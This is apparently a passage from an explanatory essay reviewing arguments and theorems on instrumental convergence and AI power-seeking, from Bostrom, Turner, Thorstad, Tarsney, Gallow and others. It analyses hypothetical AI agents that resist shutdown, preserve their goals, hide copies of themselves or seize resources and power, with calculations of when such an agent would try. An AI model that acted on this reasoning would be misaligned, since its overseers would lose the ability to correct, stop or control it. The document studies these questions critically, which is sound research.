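The published replies to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* are informal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she stops because she no longer wants a blue wall.

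The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that pressing the button is necessary for it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will have dropped by the time of the failure, since it never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent ever fails at a goal it still has. This seems right, since a patient who wants to live but refuses a drug she believes she needs is irrational when she refuses it, even if she later recovers by luck.

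Another commenter expresses the disagreement mathematically. Let V_t(s) be the value that the agent's goal at time *t* gives to a state *s*, and let t₀ be the moment of decision. The agent could maximise either of these:

E[ Σ V_t₀(s_t) ]  or  E[ Σ V_t(s_t) ]

The sums run over future times, and E means the expected value. Under the left-hand formula, Marian judges every future day by her present wish for a blue wall, so she presses the button. Under the right-hand formula, she judges each day by whatever she will want on that day, so losing the goal need not count as a loss. The commenter notes that an agent using the right-hand formula would immediately give itself very easy goals if it could.

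Southan replied that the argument assumes neither formula and does not predict that agents will change their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. In his view, the paper has a narrow target, and an AI could keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

These concessions leave most of the forecast intact, because a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its present goal will normally protect that goal, even if rationality doesn't require it to. The exception identified in the debate is an agent that looks only at the next step. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. This agent will be indifferent between them, while one that counts its lifetime output of paperclips will prefer the action that keeps its goal. Training on long tasks probably favours the longer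 view, because a system that dropped its goal halfway through would score badly.

### Thinking better

A more intelligent agent makes better decisions, so it is more likely to achieve its goals. Agents therefore have a reason to improve their reasoning and gather information. An agent might rewrite its code, run experiments, obtain more computing power or design a more capable successor. Some of these steps could conflict with preserving its goals, since a careless rewrite of its code might change them.

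The value of information to an agent is the expected utility of the best decision it could make with the information, minus that of the best decision it could make without it. In the earlier example, the pi-computing system's best choice was to gamble on moving to the faster computer, for an average of 1.6 million digits. The move had a 50% chance of success. If the system could find out in advance whether the move would succeed, it would move only when that would produce 3 million digits and otherwise stay and produce 1 million, for an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 million. The information is therefore worth 0.4 million digits, and the system should be willing to give up anything less than that to get it.

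The second system in that example, whose only goal is to reach 900,000 digits, gains nothing from the same information, because it would stay where it is no matter what it learned.

In this idealised model, the value of information is never negative. Bostrom notes that the model ignores agents who value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and agents whose thoughts others can read. Learning also takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva, once it has permanently attached itself to a rock, digests part of its brain that it no longer needs.

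Bostrom expects cognitive improvement to be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Being first might give it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against all others combined.

### Better technology and more resources

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. A new algorithm might double the number of digits of pi that a system can compute on the same hardware. A system that needed to build things would benefit from stronger materials and cheaper factories. Bostrom thinks an agent with no serious rivals would probably also want self-replicating spacecraft, because they could carry its projects beyond the solar system.

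A superintelligence has reason to pursue a new technology only if the gain, judged by its own goals, exceeds the resources needed to develop the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with everything else. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reasons to oppose them. A superintelligence whose final goal was to keep those weavers at work would have opposed the looms too. Bostrom adds that a world government might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had other good uses.

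The argument for resources is similar. Almost any project uses matter, energy, space and time, so an agent that has more of them can usually do more. A system might begin by earning money and renting computers, and later build its own power stations and factories. This assumes that the agent can turn resources into something it wants, and that getting them doesn't use up more than they are worth to it. An agent without the right technology may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort, and one that starts late may find that rivals already own everything within reach.

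Bostrom argues that even modest goals might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. Suppose a system wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them, but there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake. If each round of checks corrects 90% of any remaining mistakes, the chance of success rises from 99% to 99.9%, then to 99.99%, and so on. Each round helps less than the last but still helps, so an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking, and keep acquiring equipment for checking, as long as doing so has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

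That condition matters because the agent will stop after two rounds if each one is as bad for it as a 0.05-point fall in the chance of success. An agent may also want to use as few resources as possible. For example, a system whose goal was to prove a theorem with the least energy would have a reason not to acquire more equipment than the proof required.

An agent whose goals concern only a small territory may still want resources from outside it. If it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to plan the planet's future. An impatient agent might also expand. If it gives little weight to resources it will gain in 100 million years, it gives equally little weight to the resources it would use to launch a probe then.

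### From a useful means to a forecast of conduct

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger forecast from the list. They expect almost any superintelligence to seek independence from human infrastructure, control of its environment and as few rivals as possible. They also expect it to prefer fast plans, because slow ones leave more time for something to go wrong. A plan with a 2% chance of failing each year has only about a 13% chance of lasting 100 years, but it will almost certainly last a week. They attribute the danger to indifference rather than malice. The argument about resources applies to preferences that a system can never fully satisfy.

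Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such forecasts combine:

- Goal Realization: some means would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

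Thorstad objects that Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs still more support. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity.

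Other critics emphasise that agents can have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation might serve one of an agent's goals but not the whole set. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), convergence scenarios usually assume one overriding goal, but agents with many values have to compromise between them.

Having many goals does not by itself restrain an agent, though. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about thousands or even millions of strange things, and extra resources might help with nearly all of them. Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing the bank because they count against robbery and he gives them enough weight.

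A simple utility function shows why the weight given to human disempowerment matters. Suppose a system gains 1 unit of utility for every trillion digits of pi and loses 1,000 units if it disempowers humanity. It will leave the world's computers alone if taking them over would produce an extra 500 trillion digits, but will take them if it would produce an extra 5,000 trillion. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping", when an agent can feasibly achieve so much of one goal that it outweighs the disvalue of disempowering people. An agent might also disempower people because it gives doing so far too little negative weight. Thorstad accepts that real systems will have somewhat undesirable goals, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, but sees no good argument that the flaws will be this severe.

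As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the objection in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about how a more capable agent would weigh that objection against a goal it was actually pursuing. Thorstad also finds gaps in the theorems about power-seeking, and he cites Dmitri Gallow's results to argue that predictions of dangerous power-seeking need more assumptions about what agents want.

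### Why few people seek world power

The fact that few people try to rule the world is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everyone who tried would fail. Suppose a woman would gain 1,000 units of utility from ruling the world, has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding and would lose 10 units by trying. Her expected gain is 0.001 units, far less than the 10 she would lose, so she doesn't try. With a 90% chance of success, her expected gain would be 900 units, so she would try. We can therefore infer almost nothing from her inaction about what she would do if she were likely to succeed.

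Thorstad anticipates this reply, saying that most normal people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed. He is probably right about most people, who want friendship, leisure and the respect of their neighbours. An empire is a poor way to get these. But these are human wants, and the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect every superintelligence to share them. Rulers with strong armies have attempted conquest far more often than ordinary people have, which suggests that opportunity matters, although ambitious people are also more likely to become rulers.

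Bostrom attributes much of people's accumulation of resources to social concerns such as status, mates and influence. He argues that a superintelligence without a social life could still want a lot, because advanced technology would make resources both easier to obtain and useful for more purposes. A system that could run on many computers at once could also use far more than a person with one body and limited hours.

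A superintelligence might therefore be free of the burdens, rivals and scruples that restrain people, but its training could give it strong scruples, and another system could be just as powerful. Bostrom says that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the convergent reasons in ways that nobody fully understands. To support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a forecaster needs evidence about a system's opportunities and the weight it gives to human interests, and human history provides little evidence about either.

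### Three questions for each prediction

Before predicting that a system will pursue one of these means, a forecaster should ask which agents it would help, what it would risk, and what else the agent could do. For example, hiding a copy of itself in the desert would help an agent that expects its operators to abandon its goal. But finding the copy might alarm the operators, and persuading them to keep the project going might work better.

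| Means | Helpful to | Possible costs | Alternative to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent whose later actions would advance its goal | Effort, and a hostile reaction if people notice | A copy or successor continues the work |
| Keeping final goals | An agent that judges the future by its present goals | Lost bargains, punishment, storage | Changing the goal in return for something the agent values more |
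| Thinking better | An agent whose decisions could change | Time, computing power, accidental changes to its goals | Asking a reliable expert |
| Better technology | An agent that will use it enough to repay the investment | Development, and the risk that opponents will use it | Making do with existing tools |
| More resources | An agent that can still turn them into something it wants | Acquisition, and conflict with their owners | Using present resources more efficiently |

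All five means could help the pi-computing system compute more digits. The system that wants a high score has a reason to protect the score reading and the equipment that produces it, but it needs to protect itself only if the reading depends on its survival. The means useful to the instruction-following system depend on what it learned in training. If the limits it learned include letting its operators stop or retrain it, resisting them would work against its goal.

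## Calculating choices when the goal is unknown

A list of useful means shows what would help an agent, but not how likely the agent is to choose it. To estimate that probability, a forecaster can treat the system's goal as randomly chosen. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown or stay on and then bring about one of three other outcomes. The forecaster doesn't know which of the four outcomes the system prefers, so she gives each a 1/4 probability of being its favorite. She should then expect it to accept shutdown with probability 1/4 and stay on with probability 3/4.

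Staying on is more likely only because it leads to three outcomes that could be the favourite, while shutdown is just one. The forecaster has used a randomly drawn goal, meaning a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome in advance.

### Adding the risk of failure

In this example the system can stay on without any risk. But an attempt to gain power could fail, which might leave the system worse off than if it had done nothing. The following illustration shows how much that matters, using numbers based on simple assumptions rather than measurements of a real system.

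Let the system's present situation have a utility *S* somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If it tries to gain power and fails, it gets 0. If it succeeds, which has probability *q*, it can pick the best of *n* other outcomes. The forecaster draws the utility of each of these independently, again with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the best of them has utility *M*, the system will try when

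q × M > S

Because *S* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below q × M is simply q × M. The best of *n* such draws averages n/(n+1), which is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for nine. So the probability that the system tries is

P(try) = q × n/(n+1)

With nine outcomes to choose from, the probability that the system tries is 0.45 if its chance of success, *q*, is 0.5, and 0.81 if *q* is 0.9. Adding more outcomes can't raise this probability above *q*.

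The result changes if the forecaster learns that the system is already doing well, with a present situation worth, say, 0.9. If the chance of success is 90%, an attempt at even a perfect outcome is worth only 0.9, so the system never tries. If the chance is 95%, it tries when the best of the nine outcomes is worth more than 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The probability of that is 1 − 0.947⁹, or about 39%, so a small improvement in the odds can make a system that is already doing well much more dangerous.

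The result also depends on the outcomes' values being independent. If the system valued all nine outcomes equally, having nine would be no better than having one, and the probability of an attempt at 90% odds would fall from 0.81 to 0.45. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney mentions independent uniform draws as one way to get such numbers. He thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how often an agent would seek power when it had little chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. He thinks the difficulty is justifying any particular distribution.

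### Counting the goals that favour power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a particular distribution. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total.

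Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well the agent could do from a given state under many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could expect starting from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

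The main example is a small building where an agent can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right, or shut down. It can't reverse any of these choices. Each room has two spots beyond the entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay at the lower spot, but if it visits the upper one, it must return on the next step.

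Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher. The lower spot in the left-hand room has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. This value is between the other two because an agent that prefers the upper spot can be there only half the time.

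These figures still depend on how the forecaster draws the rewards. If she were certain the agent cared only about being shut down, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. By their definition, most reward functions favour the right-hand room over the left if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many permutations favour the right as the left.

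For example, Thorstad imagines an agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3, the two spots on the left 2 each, the two on the right 1 each and everything else 0. This agent will shut down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the right-hand spots, it will go right. If we instead swap the rewards for shutdown and the lower left-hand spot, it will go left.

The proof relies on the right-hand room offering everything the left-hand one does, under different labels, and something more. If a reward function favours the left, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces one that favours the right. This pairs each permutation that favours the left with one that favours the right, so at least as many permutations favour the right as the left.

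One result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For any particular state, most reward functions won't lead such an agent to stay there for ever if it has several states to choose from. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays in one "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Survival is therefore the best choice under most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

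The result doesn't imply that an agent will avoid a state it can leave. A robot may cross the middle of a room on its way somewhere, even though standing there for ever wouldn't be optimal under most reward functions. The more powerful state isn't always better under most reward functions, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most of them. Power is an average over goals, so a state can be powerful because it allows very high reward under a few goals, even if most would be better served elsewhere.

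They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems concern a single agent's options, and that agent could in principle want more options in order to help people.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same kind of count to reach an absurd conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within it but never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. In the example with four outcomes, replacing shutdown with 97 ways of counting sheep would raise the probability that the system retires from 1/4 to 97/100.

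If we accept this result, there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. A more natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting. If 97 ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one shutdown state, we can't infer that an agent will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

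A defender of the theorems could say that staying on offers more variety than Dreamland, because a system that stays on can affect the world, and many goals concern the world while few concern imaginary sheep. This seems right, but it depends on which differences the system is likely to care about. A forecaster can't judge that without some knowledge of the system's goals, which counting states doesn't provide.

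Thorstad also objects that counting permutations reveals little about how a given agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, and helping is the best choice in only 6 of them. It would be silly to conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the share of assignments in which helping is best, but it would not make him any more dangerous.

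The objection works because we know a lot about how people come to have their values. Someone who knew nothing about a mind might have no better starting point than to treat all 24 assignments alike. But this is still an assumption, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad expects a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity, but his prediction also needs evidence about training.

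### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner later changed his mind about studying optimal policies. A critic had argued online that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computing power, so it was a poor guide to systems people could build. Turner defended his approach at the time, but he now thinks the critic was right and that ignoring the point was a serious mistake. He still believes the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan with goals of their own, which may differ from the reward used to train them.

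*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) had already dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally. It requires only that a decision-making procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that rearranging its goals can switch its choice from one set of actions to another. Turner and Tadepalli considered a range of procedures, from optimal choice to random choice to learning from experience, and found that many are retargetable. Retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. If we can turn every goal that leads to shutdown into *n* different goals that lead elsewhere, without producing any goal twice, then the goals that lead elsewhere outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least *n* to one.

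Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied this argument to what an agent might learn. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end would both explain the agent's behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

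Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else. Rewards for states it never visited in training can't have affected its behaviour during training, so we can rearrange those rewards in any way and the resulting goal will still fit the training.

Suppose that under one such goal the agent would choose to shut down. Shutdown happens once, so the agent receives its reward once. Other states are recurrent, so the agent can return to them repeatedly. If the agent prefers shutdown to repeated visits to one of these states, shutdown must have the higher reward. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly by staying on, so it no longer chooses shutdown. With *n* suitable recurrent states, these swaps turn every goal that favours shutdown into *n* different goals that don't, and the agent avoids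 shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the goals. This minimum is 3/4 for three such states, as in the example with four outcomes, and 99% for 99 states.

The agent has to be patient enough for the repeated visits to matter. If it reaches a state on its third step and never leaves, the discounted number of visits is γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.5 when γ is 0.5. A very impatient agent might therefore prefer the immediate reward for shutdown.

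Krakovna and Kramar also make the simplifying assumptions that the agent learns a goal, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because, if every available state had a negative reward, the agent might choose the one it had to visit only once. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set.

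The last two assumptions are the hardest to accept. A system that has moved from a laboratory to an office will still meet familiar documents, people and requests. The shutdown state must also be new, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that has practised accepting shutdown during training. And nothing shows that training picks evenly among the goals that fit. It may strongly favour some, such as the simpler ones. The theorem does show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown later, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one of them.

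### Four definitions of power

The theorems so far assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. Others, such as those of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assume particular rules for gaining and spending resources. Tarsney wanted a more general result, so he used decision trees. An agent makes choices, chance events happen in between, and every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery over these outcomes. At any point in the tree, the agent's power depends on the range of lotteries it can still bring about.

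His random agent maximises expected utility and tosses a coin when two options are equally good. He makes only three assumptions about where its utility function comes from:

- Symmetry: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- Regularity: no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, unless the region itself has zero volume.
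- Non-uniformity: the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

He then compares four ways in which one option, A, could give an agent more power than another, B.

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and more | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A's range extends beyond B's in every direction | It chooses A with probability 1 |
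| Permuted inclusion | A would offer every lottery that B does, and more, if we relabelled the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | A's range would extend beyond B's in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A |

A is more likely when it includes every lottery the alternative offers, but not certain, because the agent's favourite lottery may be available either way. For example, an agent that is still running could do nothing, which might have the same results as being shut down. If so, survival includes everything shutdown offers and usually more. Free information works the same way, since the agent can always ignore it.

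Interiority is stronger. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent with little money can give any one of them a 50% chance, with the rest split equally between the other two. With more money, it can raise the 50% to 80%. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the extra money raises its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85. Any agent with a preference among the outcomes would gain something. This one would accept up to about a 26% risk of the worst outcome to get the money.

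Relabelling lets us compare options that lead to different outcomes, but the predictions are weaker. Tarsney gives a case in which going up produces outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, going down includes the lottery that going up provides, and one more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and an agent with the opposite preference will go down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely.

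Inclusion and interiority apply to few real decisions, because almost every choice closes off something that another choice would leave open. For example, a system that moves to a bigger computer may lose the trust of the people who ran the old one. Tarsney thinks the two definitions may still be useful approximations, just as the theorem about free information is useful even though information is rarely free.

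### Why no measure of power ranks every option

Tarsney proves that if we assume only symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity, no single numerical measure of power exists for which a random agent is more likely, in every situation, to choose the option with the higher number.

For example, an agent might have two options for influencing which of ten possible outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

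An agent that is easy to please might give one terrible outcome a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the terrible outcome, but at most 11/12 if it makes one of the good outcomes more likely instead. An agent that is hard to please might give one wonderful outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 3/12 if it makes the wonderful outcome more likely, but only 1/9 if it rules out one of the others.

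Neither type of agent favours any outcome in advance, because the terrible or wonderful outcome could be any of the ten. So two forecasters could both satisfy the assumptions and still make opposite predictions, if one expected mostly easy-to-please agents and the other mostly hard-to-please ones. To decide between them, we need to know something about the process that produces the goals.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. It includes every lottery available in any other situation, so no expected-utility maximiser can prefer lacking it for its own sake. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but the argument changes only slightly for an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Both the easily pleased agent and the demanding one would want that ability.

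They might still not try to get it. Tarsney notes that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already expect very good results without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. The contented system in the earlier calculation already expected very good results, since its situation was worth 0.9. If a future superintelligence lives among rivals who can punish it, and can expect at most a modest gain in influence, the theorems may be of little use for predicting what it will do.

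One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

### Three biases, and none towards survival

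In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts with a randomly drawn goal but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could be. He assumes that a forecaster expects the same average number for every world, that numbers above and below the average are equally likely, and that learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another.

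Under these assumptions, if Sia makes a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. She is as likely to choose losing a fortune as gaining one, because she is as likely to dislike being rich as to like it. Gallow finds three biases once there are more options or later decisions.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages over good and bad ones, so it usually comes out near the middle. An act with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad. Gallow shows that if the utilities of worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

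σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability of world *W* if Sia performs the act. This is σ for a certain result and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely ones. If Sia has one act with a certain result and two acts with four equally likely results each, she will choose the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she now prefers. She may also care about the change itself, so she compares three outcomes: changing her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *a*, and keeping them and getting *b*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

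For similar reasons, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which she sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, she has a one-in-ten chance of liking the first best, so she waits nine times in ten. The bias exists both for an agent that commits to a complete plan at the start and for one that works out what it will want to do at each later stage.

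But having more choices doesn't always mean living longer. In another of his cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. This bias is weaker if she decides one round at a time.

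Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive improvement. Pursuing some of these may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know in advance what she would decide after becoming more intelligent. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. If every outcome includes the act that produced it, his lower bound on the chance that Sia chooses any given act is 25% when she has three acts available and 12.5% when she has four.

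### Which goals count as most goals

Tarsney and Gallow both model ignorance with a probability distribution, but they disagree mainly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, two choices can lead to the same outcome. Gallow mostly considers what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which every possible world includes a record of the choice that led to it, and Sia may care about that record. "Alive but doing nothing" and "shut down" are then different worlds, even if everything else about them is the same. The outcomes available through survival no longer include the outcome of shutdown, so neither inclusion nor interiority can rank the two choices.

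In a small example, one door leads to a choice between a car, a holiday and a piano, and another leads only to the car. An agent that cares only about the prize takes the first door whenever it likes the holiday or the piano best, which happens two times in three. If it likes the car best, it chooses either door with equal probability. It therefore takes the first door with probability 2/3 + 1/6, or about 83%. If the agent might also care which door it used, the car behind the second door becomes a fourth outcome with its own utility, and the probability of taking the first door falls to 3/4.

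Gallow defends his description by saying that the real world is a grand world. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the planet. Tarsney agrees that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, we can never be certain that they will seek power. But he thinks that someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, so the agent might still be more likely to seek power than to avoid it.

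Gallow's independence assumption is harder to defend. If Sia would love a world with a trillion more digits of pi, she would probably also love the same world with one extra grain of sand. Treating her desires about these two worlds as unrelated makes them far more chaotic than those of any agent we could usefully describe as having a goal. The natural reply to Dreamland, that an agent will value similar worlds similarly, therefore also counts against Gallow's results.

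It doesn't simply restore the case for power, though. If the agent hardly cares which door it uses, the probability that it takes the first door returns to about 83%. But if it also values the three prizes almost equally, being able to choose between them is worth very little, and any independent preference between the doors, however slight, moves the probability towards 1/2. A forecaster therefore has to judge both whether the system cares how it gets a result and how much better its favourite result would be than the next one.

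These judgements require some idea of what the system wants. A system that computes pi values the number of digits, and its present situation is probably poor compared with what near-absolute power could offer, so the model predicts that it would try to take power even at moderate odds. The system with a high score resembles the contented one, which tries only if acting is more likely to succeed than leaving things alone. The instruction-following system may care a great deal about how it gets a result, so a goal drawn at random is less useful for predicting its behaviour than for predicting that of the other two.

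## Using what is known about the goals

A forecaster rarely has to treat a system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. She may know whether the system would still value more resources once it had plenty, what its developers rewarded in training, or how well it understands morality. Any of these facts can change the forecast.

### Satiable goals and large gambles

Suppose an agent can stake everything it has on an attempt to gain ten billion times its present resources. Whether it should try depends on how its utility grows with its resources. If utility is proportional to resources, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is better than one in ten billion, because the average result is then better than what it has now.

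A satiable goal is one that an agent can almost fully achieve with limited resources. A simple example is

U(R) = R / (R + 1)

This is 0.5 when R is 1 and 0.9 when R is 9, and it never reaches 1. An agent that starts with R = 1 would go from 0.5 to almost 1 if it won and to 0 if it lost, so it needs about a one in two chance of winning. The table adds two other common utility functions.

| Utility | Value now (R = 1) | Value after winning | Chance of success needed |
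|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| √R | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| R/(R + 1) | 0.5 | Almost 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| log R | 0 | About 23 | Certainty |

Every function here except the first makes the agent risk-averse about resources, meaning that it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. But an agent with a utility of √R would still risk everything at odds that almost any person would think insane. An agent with a utility of log R would never risk everything, whatever the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Besides knowing that a system is risk-averse, then, a forecaster needs to know whether its utility has a ceiling and how bad it considers a total loss.

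The odds an agent will accept also depend on how much it already has. With the satiable utility function, an agent with R = 9 needs a 90% chance of success before it will try, while one with R = 0.1 will try at about 9%. Satiable agents are therefore most dangerous when they have few resources, and giving them more might make them safer. That would not restrain the agent whose utility is proportional to its resources, because it accepts the same long odds for the same multiple of its resources however much it has.

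Caution also depends on whether it is safe for the agent to do nothing. Suppose the satiable agent has R = 1 but thinks there is a 60% chance that its operators will soon take everything away. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the agent will take any gamble with a better than one in five chance of success.

If an agent's goal can be fully satisfied, we can still predict that the agent will try to stay in existence and keep its goal, provided its later actions would make a difference. But we can no longer predict that it will risk what it has to gain ever more resources.

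### More resources for more certainty

Bostrom's paperclip-maker, which wanted only 32 paperclips but kept checking them, suggests a reply: perhaps even a satiable agent will want everything after all.

The reply works only for steps that are safer than doing nothing. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of achieving its goal, and that seizing the world's resources would make success certain. If the attempt has a 1% chance of failing, and failure would leave the agent no chance of achieving its goal, trying would reduce its chance of success from 99.9% to 99%. It should try only if the attempt is more than 99.9% likely to work. It might still buy a spare computer, because that is cheap and nobody is likely to object.

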